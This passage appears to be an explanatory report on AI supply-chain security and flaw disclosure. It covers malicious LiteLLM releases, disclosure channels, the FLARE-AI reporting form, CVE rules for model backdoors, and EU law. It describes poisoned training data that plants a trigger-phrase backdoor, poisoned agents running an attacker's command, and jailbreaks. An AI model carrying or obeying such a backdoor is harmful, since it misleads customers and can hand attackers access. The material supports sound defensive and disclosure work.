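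Installing every release immediately fixes known flaws quickly but would have exposed an operator to all three malicious versions. Staying on an old version leaves known flaws unpatched. In March, LiteLLM told affected users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later verified release. Version 1.82.6 was free of the malicious code, but it contained CVE-2026-42271. Attackers were exploiting that flaw by June 8, 76 days after the malicious releases, and operators who had not updated since pinning 1.82.6 still had it.

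A short delay avoids most of this conflict. Let $p$ be the chance that a new release is malicious and that somebody discovers this while the operator waits, and $q$ the chance that an attacker exploits the old version during the same time. Either event could cost the operator all its keys, so if the damage is similar, waiting makes sense when

$$p > q$$

For a routine release that fixes no known flaw, $q$ is close to zero and the operator can wait a week. For a fix to a flaw that attackers are already using on gateways open to the internet, $q$ may be much larger than $p$ after even a few hours. Three of the dozens of versions that LiteLLM published in 2026 were malicious, which is a high rate for ordinary software, but most releases were safe.

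A one-day delay would have avoided all three, since PyPI had blocked each of them within about three hours. Waiting a month would have added nothing in these cases, though a less noticeable attack could take much longer to discover. A delay works only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime, but that person need not be a user harmed by it. *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), a warning about version 1.107.0 from the security company Socket, appeared about two hours after the release.

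| Policy | Against a known flaw | Against a malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| Install every release at once | Good | Poor |
| Pin one version indefinitely | Poor | Good, if that version is clean |
| Pin, and update after a short wait | Good, unless attackers are already using the flaw | Would have avoided all three |
| Verify the signature | No effect | Would have missed the October release |
| Compare the package with the public code | No effect | Would probably have caught all three |
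| Keep the gateway off the public internet | Keeps most attackers away | No effect |
| Restrict outgoing connections | Limits theft | Limits theft |

The travel company could combine these policies. It would pin LiteLLM and all its dependencies, using hashes for Python packages and Docker images, so that nothing changes until an employee approves it. Build tools and scanners need pinning too, as the Trivy attack showed. The company would wait a week before installing routine updates and a day before installing security fixes, but it would install a fix without waiting if attackers were already using the flaw.

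In that emergency, the company can reduce $q$ before it installs anything. It can immediately block access to the gateway from outside its network, which gives it a few hours to check the new version. The most useful check is to compare the package with LiteLLM's public code. In March the attackers uploaded packages directly to PyPI, and in October they built from a different repository, so in both cases the packages should have differed from the official code. After the March attack, LiteLLM made this comparison for its older releases. The company could then start the new version on a machine with no real keys and watch where it tries to connect. If it cannot restrict access to the gateway, it should install the fix sooner and accept the small risk of a malicious release.

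Backported fixes also give companies less to check when they upgrade. The December fix for CVE-2026-145672 was available in four release series, so a company on 1.103.9 only had to move to 1.103.10. But backports offer no protection if an attacker controls the system that publishes them.

For its most severe flaws, LiteLLM plans to send fixes to organisations through a private registry first, and publish the patch and advisory later. This would give those organisations time to update before attackers can study the fix, but everyone else would stay vulnerable for longer without knowing it. The plan also assumes that nobody else finds the flaw before then. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secret flaws each year, or only about 1.4% over 90 days. With AI agents searching the same public code, the rate for LiteLLM could be much higher, so the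 private period should be days rather than months.

The travel company can limit what a thief would gain, whichever version it runs. Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables, and giving each team its own virtual key. It also recommends the same limits on outgoing connections that suit agents and serving engines. These limits would have helped against both kinds of attack. The malicious releases sent stolen secrets to addresses that looked like LiteLLM's. An employee reading a log might easily have taken these addresses for genuine, but they would not have been on a list of approved addresses.

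## Reporting and tracking a flaw in a model

Researchers who find a flaw in LiteLLM can report it to the developers, and operators can then look up the flaw's CVE to see which versions to replace. Someone who finds a backdoor in a model may have nowhere to send the report, or may learn that the developer doesn't consider the behaviour a security flaw. NIST's AI profile recommends that organisations include model vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies, but most AI companies' policies don't mention AI.

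### Which reports AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from the research firm Gartner's lists for nine product categories, because many companies call their products AI with little justification. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file, the standard file where a website lists its contact for security reports. They also searched the bug bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and checked the company's website.

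The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounty programmes, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine-learning platforms. A company without a channel may still read a report sent to its general address, but the person who found the flaw can't count on a reply or on protection from legal action.

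Only 48 companies mentioned AI in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accept or exclude some common kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in a model's input) | 10 | 4 |
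| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies generally accept reports of flaws that expose data or their own intellectual property, and are less willing to accept complaints about what a model writes. Google explains in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excludes some that it can't fix directly.

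These are fair reasons not to pay a bounty, but weaker reasons to reject a report. Someone who noticed that the phrase "copper lantern" made the travel company's assistant recommend one hotel would not know the cause. If she called it data poisoning, most of the few companies with a stated position would accept the report, but if she called it misleading output, more than half would reject it.

The figures describe 2025, and policies were changing fast. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes through August 2025. The first was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty programme.

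### What a FLARE-AI report contains

People who want to report a flaw also face a confusing choice of forms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's form for security researchers has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Most ask for a model's name but have no separate field for its version, or for whether the reporter used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers need these details to find the fault.

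FLARE-AI, the open-source system that Longpre and colleagues propose, produces a single report that many organisations can use. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question stops the submission and displays guidance on contacting the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Reporters must fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30.

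A researcher reporting the travel company's backdoor might enter the following:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The travel company's assistant, used through its website, with the date |
| Description | Recommends one hotel when a question contains "copper lantern" |
| Steps to reproduce | Ask 200 questions about hotels, with and without the phrase |
| Statistical evidence | The hotel came up 150 times with the phrase and twice without it |
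| Who is affected | Customers and competing hotels |
| Cause | Unknown |
| Plans for disclosure | Publication in 30 days; not public yet |

FLARE-AI saves the answers in a structured format that other programs can read, and can convert them for recipients that use different forms. The researcher can download the file and send it herself, or have the software send it to recipients she chooses from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and flaw databases.

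FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of reports by default, so there is no single store of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal. This also makes duplicates harder to catch, and some security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted worried that near-identical reports could flood the system.

A detailed form doesn't guarantee a clear report. The paper's sample report describes how someone extracted a layer of weights from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system. An engineer who received it would have to ask which models were at risk.

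### One flaw in several companies' models

A prompt that jailbreaks one company's model often works on other companies' models. The person who finds it now has to fill in a different form for each developer, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. With FLARE-AI, the finder would select every affected model, and the software would add the developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report. For flaws that affect many models, the design also includes CERT/CC as coordinator.

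Agreeing on a publication date is harder than sending the report. React's team prepared a patch and announced the flaw four days after receiving the report. When five AI labs receive the same report, one might add a filter in an afternoon while another needs several months to retrain its model. If the fastest lab announces its repair, attackers can try the same prompt on the other labs' models. A FLARE-AI report can include the researcher's intended publication date, but a coordinator would still have to negotiate a date that everyone accepts. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely.

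Disclosure of poisoned training data would be even harder to coordinate. If the hotel owner's posts were in a public crawl, every model trained on that crawl might have the same backdoor, but the researcher could name only the assistant she had tested. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work flaws that spread through shared training data or fine-tuned copies of a model.

The form has had only limited evaluation so far. A consultation between June and August 2025 involved 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and four from coordination bodies. Security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had previously found, and their complaints led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. These changes made the form easier to use, but nobody has yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Several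 organisations have committed to receiving its reports, and their response will probably matter more than the form's design.

### Whether a model's behaviour can be a vulnerability

A report may reach the right people and still not lead to a CVE. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. It compares attacks on a model to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form. The database works correctly, and the website is at fault for passing the commands on. Similarly, a jailbroken model applies its weights as trained, and the application around it should have limited what the user could do. Nearly every model is open to such attacks, so a CVE for one of them would give its users nothing specific to fix.

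Longpre and colleagues also describe practical difficulties. A model's answers vary, so no sharp line separates a model exploited by an attacker from one working normally. Most people use models that run on the developer's servers, where they can't see version numbers and may be unable to reproduce a problem after the developer changes something.

Others want to build on existing processes for managing vulnerabilities. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, by Spring and Householder (2021) of CERT/CC, considers the effects of assigning CVEs to flaws in machine-learning algorithms and models, following such flaws through each stage of vulnerability management from discovery onwards. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for using established channels where possible and preparing the CVE Program for AI. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure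 for AI*, propose a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined purpose and scope. This would include bias, which often doesn't fit the definition of a vulnerability.

Variable answers make a flaw harder to confirm, but statistics can deal with that. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ on each test, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in $n$ independent tests is

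$$P(\text{nothing seen}) = (1-p)^n$$

In the largest agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned, the rare-string trigger produced the attacker's command on 1.8% of single tries. A developer who tested 50 different requests once each would miss the flaw 40% of the time and might wrongly dismiss the report. The report should therefore give the number of tests and the results with and without the trigger. According to Longpre and colleagues, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference tried this approach. Participants received a description of a model's intended behaviour and submitted statistical evidence of departures from it, and an independent panel settled disputes.

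Missing version numbers are a serious obstacle for hosted models, but a hash can identify an exact set of published weights. A flaw with no clear fix can still receive a CVE, since under the 2024 version of the CVE Program's rules, numbering authorities were to assign one whether or not a fix existed.

NVIDIA's point about weaknesses common to all models is harder to answer. A CVE for one chatbot's vulnerability to jailbreaking would be of little use, because other chatbots can be jailbroken too. But the point doesn't apply to a backdoor in one set of weights, because users who know about the backdoor can avoid those weights. NVIDIA accepts that deliberately poisoned weights may warrant a CVE, although it thinks checking the origin and integrity of models is often a better way to handle them.

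### Testing the CVE rules on two flaws

The CVE Program has moved towards including AI without settling how to treat models. The minutes of a 2023 board meeting list a problem in a model's training as an example of something that is not a vulnerability (CVE Program (2023)). The following year the program made its rules technology-neutral. Its AI working group later surveyed members on which cases deserved a CVE, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) from January describe the answers as "surprisingly mixed". By October the group had drafted a playbook, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The program does not appear to have published a final version.

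The general rules, last updated in August 2026, are therefore the best guide to its current position. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or conditions that allow a breach of a security policy. Two examples show how far this reaches:

| Question | Crash in a serving engine | Backdoor in published weights |
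|---|---|---|
| What is the product? | vLLM, in numbered versions | A set of weights, identified by a hash |
| What is the harm? | Users lose the service | Depends on the planted behaviour |
| Does it qualify for a CVE? | Yes | At the numbering authority's discretion |
| What can users do? | Install a fixed version | Stop using the weights, or switch to a clean version |

The vLLM flaw that lets a remote user crash the engine is easy to classify as a vulnerability because the CVE Program lists reduced availability as a security impact. The flaw already has an identifier, CVE-2026-54234. The program's rules exclude attacks that only flood a server with requests, unless the server's developers left out a common defence.

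Whether a backdoor counts as a vulnerability is less certain. Under the rules, authorities "MAY" treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, and backdoors are one of the examples. This fits when a stranger downloads a clean model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result. It fits less well when the poisoned data came from a web crawl, because no clean version of that model ever existed. An authority would then have to rely on the general definition of a vulnerability.

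Whether a backdoor qualifies also depends on the behaviour it plants. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command clearly gives the attacker more access, which the CVE Program counts as a security impact. One that makes the agent recommend a mediocre hotel probably doesn't qualify, even if the attacker planted it the same way. Getting a harmful prompt past a safety filter usually wouldn't count either, because the program's rules exclude ways around detection methods that are inherently imperfect.

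If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, CVE numbering authorities should normally agree. A lab that admits to a backdoor in its weights could therefore probably get a CVE for it, but if the lab doesn't cooperate, a researcher reporting the backdoor would depend on an authority's judgement. Authorities should use their discretion to assign a CVE when published weights contain a dangerous backdoor, since it would give everyone who had downloaded the files a common warning to look for.

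### The AI Vulnerability Database

The hotel backdoor could still go into AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, which accepts problems outside the CVE definition. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs it, and anyone can contribute. AVID sorts problems by their effect (security, ethics or performance) and by the stage of development where they arise. Its categories include data poisoning.

An AVID entry is either a vulnerability, which describes a general weakness, or a report, which describes a particular case. One report concerns a small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model scored the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. Someone had pointed this out on Twitter in March 2022, but the report has a 2025 number.

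The database is far from complete. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities on the database's website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and only ten reports. Two reports were from 2025, so the project was still active, but not continuously. By comparison, the CVE Program published more than 48,000 records in 2025 alone. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases of actual or alleged harm, had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to the same paper.

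The lack of an AVID entry is therefore almost no evidence that a model is safe. The database is more useful for its shared vocabulary and as a place to publish flaws that don't qualify for a CVE. Its operators don't appear to coordinate fixes or pass reports to developers, so a researcher who reports a flaw there should also contact the developer.

### Tracing a flaw with a bill of materials

After a flaw becomes public, a company has to find out which of its models are affected. A software bill of materials can show which programs contain a vulnerable library, but a model trained with that library doesn't contain it. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes an inventory that also links each model to the data and code that produced it. Each record is signed, so a later change to a dataset, program or set of weights can be detected.

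Suppose a library that the travel company uses for training receives a new CVE. With TAIBOM, its engineers could trace the flaw in four steps:

1. Search the software inventories attached to the training code for the library and its affected versions.
2. Find every training run that used that code.
3. Look up the weights that each run produced.
4. Find the assistants that now use those weights.

If six of the company's 40 training runs used the vulnerable library, and two of the resulting models are in service, the engineers can start with those two. The trace doesn't show that anything is wrong with them. The flaw might have let an intruder alter the weights during training, or it might have affected only a feature that the company never used. Updating the library protects future runs but doesn't change existing weights, so the engineers should also check the training machines for signs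 of a break-in and retest the models.

The two main formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have extensions for AI. Safronov and colleagues compare them with TAIBOM as follows:

| Task | TAIBOM | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a training dataset | Signed entry with hash, source, access time and licence | File or package with a checksum | Data component with hashes |
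| Record a CVE | Linked to the training or serving code | Linked to a file or package | Detailed entry for a component |
| Trace the CVE to a trained model | Yes | No | No |

TAIBOM's designers made this comparison in 2025, and it seems too harsh on the other two formats. In their summary, they say neither format can detect tampering with a dataset, although they acknowledge elsewhere that both can store hashes. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, can also record that a model was trained on a particular dataset. A developer with a working SPDX or CycloneDX system could probably add most of the missing links to it. Safronov and colleagues describe how TAIBOM would handle these tasks but do not measure how well it works in a real company.

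An inventory cannot reveal poisoned data that nobody has identified. Assessing data for poisoning is one of TAIBOM's suggested uses, but the hotel owner's posts would receive valid signatures along with the rest of the forum. Safronov and colleagues note that "trusted" in their system does not necessarily mean "secure".

Signing petabytes of data is slow, so one proposal is to divide the data into blocks and sign only a sample of them. Some tampering can then go undetected. If the developer signs a random share $s$ of the blocks and an intruder later alters $k$ of them, the chance of missing every change is about $(1-s)^k$. With 1% of blocks signed, the developer would miss every change 8% of the time if 250 blocks were altered, and 82% of the time if 20 were altered.

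Once someone has identified the poisoned data, the inventory can show which models it reached. A company that has supplied those models to others also needs a way to withdraw its earlier assurances about them, which Safronov and colleagues leave to future work.

### What EU law requires

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some flaws to the authorities. The Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Under Article 14 of the version adopted in 2024, a manufacturer that finds out attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the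 manufacturer must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines.

These duties apply to AI software as they do to other products. A company that sells a product containing vLLM would have to report an exploited flaw in vLLM, even though others wrote the code. Volunteers who contribute to vLLM without selling it generally have no such duty. A model that people use only through a website may fall outside the Act, but the servers behind an application that customers install can count as part of the product.

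The Act does not directly specify whether weights distributed on their own are software. If they are part of a commercial product, however, a backdoor in them would probably count as a vulnerability, which the Act defines broadly as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The manufacturer would have to report the backdoor under Article 14 only after getting reliable evidence that an attacker had used it. Such evidence is hard to get for a poisoned model, so the duty is likely to produce many more reports about serving engines and gateways than about models.

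Longpre and colleagues note that the Act also requires manufacturers to adopt a process for coordinated disclosure. That requirement takes effect in December 2027 and should reduce the number of AI vendors without a reporting channel, at least among those that sell products in the EU. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for regulators, so a company that uses it would still have to notify the authorities itself.

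### More CVEs and fewer details

The growing number of CVEs makes it harder to track flaws even in ordinary software. By about mid-April 2026, the year's count had reached 18,247, up 27.9% on the same period in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135 for the full year, compared with 48,171 in 2025. His forecast was probably too low, since Lbath and colleagues reported in November that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities had more than doubled.

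The US National Vulnerability Database could not keep up with new CVEs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that NIST added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. At that rate, about 28,000 of the new CVEs in Gamblin's forecast would have gone without details.

According to AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed*, NIST has concentrated since April on three groups of flaws: those in the KEV catalog, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in "critical software", such as programs with special privileges or access to sensitive data. NIST aims to process flaws in the KEV catalog within one business day. Flaws outside the three groups still appear in the database, but NIST has not scheduled a date for adding details such as a list of affected products.

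The LiteLLM flaws in the KEV catalog therefore get quick attention. A flaw in a less common serving engine might not, unless attackers exploit it or a federal agency uses the engine. Without that attention, the engine's operators have to rely on the numbering authority's record, which can be wrong, as the duplicate identifier for a vLLM flaw showed. They should also check the project's security notices. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they can email NIST and ask it to add details to a CVE that matters to them.

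AI accounts for part of the extra work. At a forum in July, numbering authorities and software maintainers described a sharp rise in reports, including duplicates, false positives and flaws that AI had made up. Participants wanted better data and more support for open-source projects, but reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the CVE Program (CVE Program (2026)).

Gamblin argued at the same forum that a larger catalogue doesn't by itself mean greater danger, because only a small share of CVEs require urgent action. That is true, but someone still has to identify the urgent ones.

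The CVE Program is also testing a way for leading AI labs to assign CVEs to flaws that their systems discover. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a lab must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and check for duplicates. It must also suggest a fix where feasible, unless the maintainers don't want one. These conditions should help overworked maintainers, but the pilot provides no guidance on flaws in the labs' own models.
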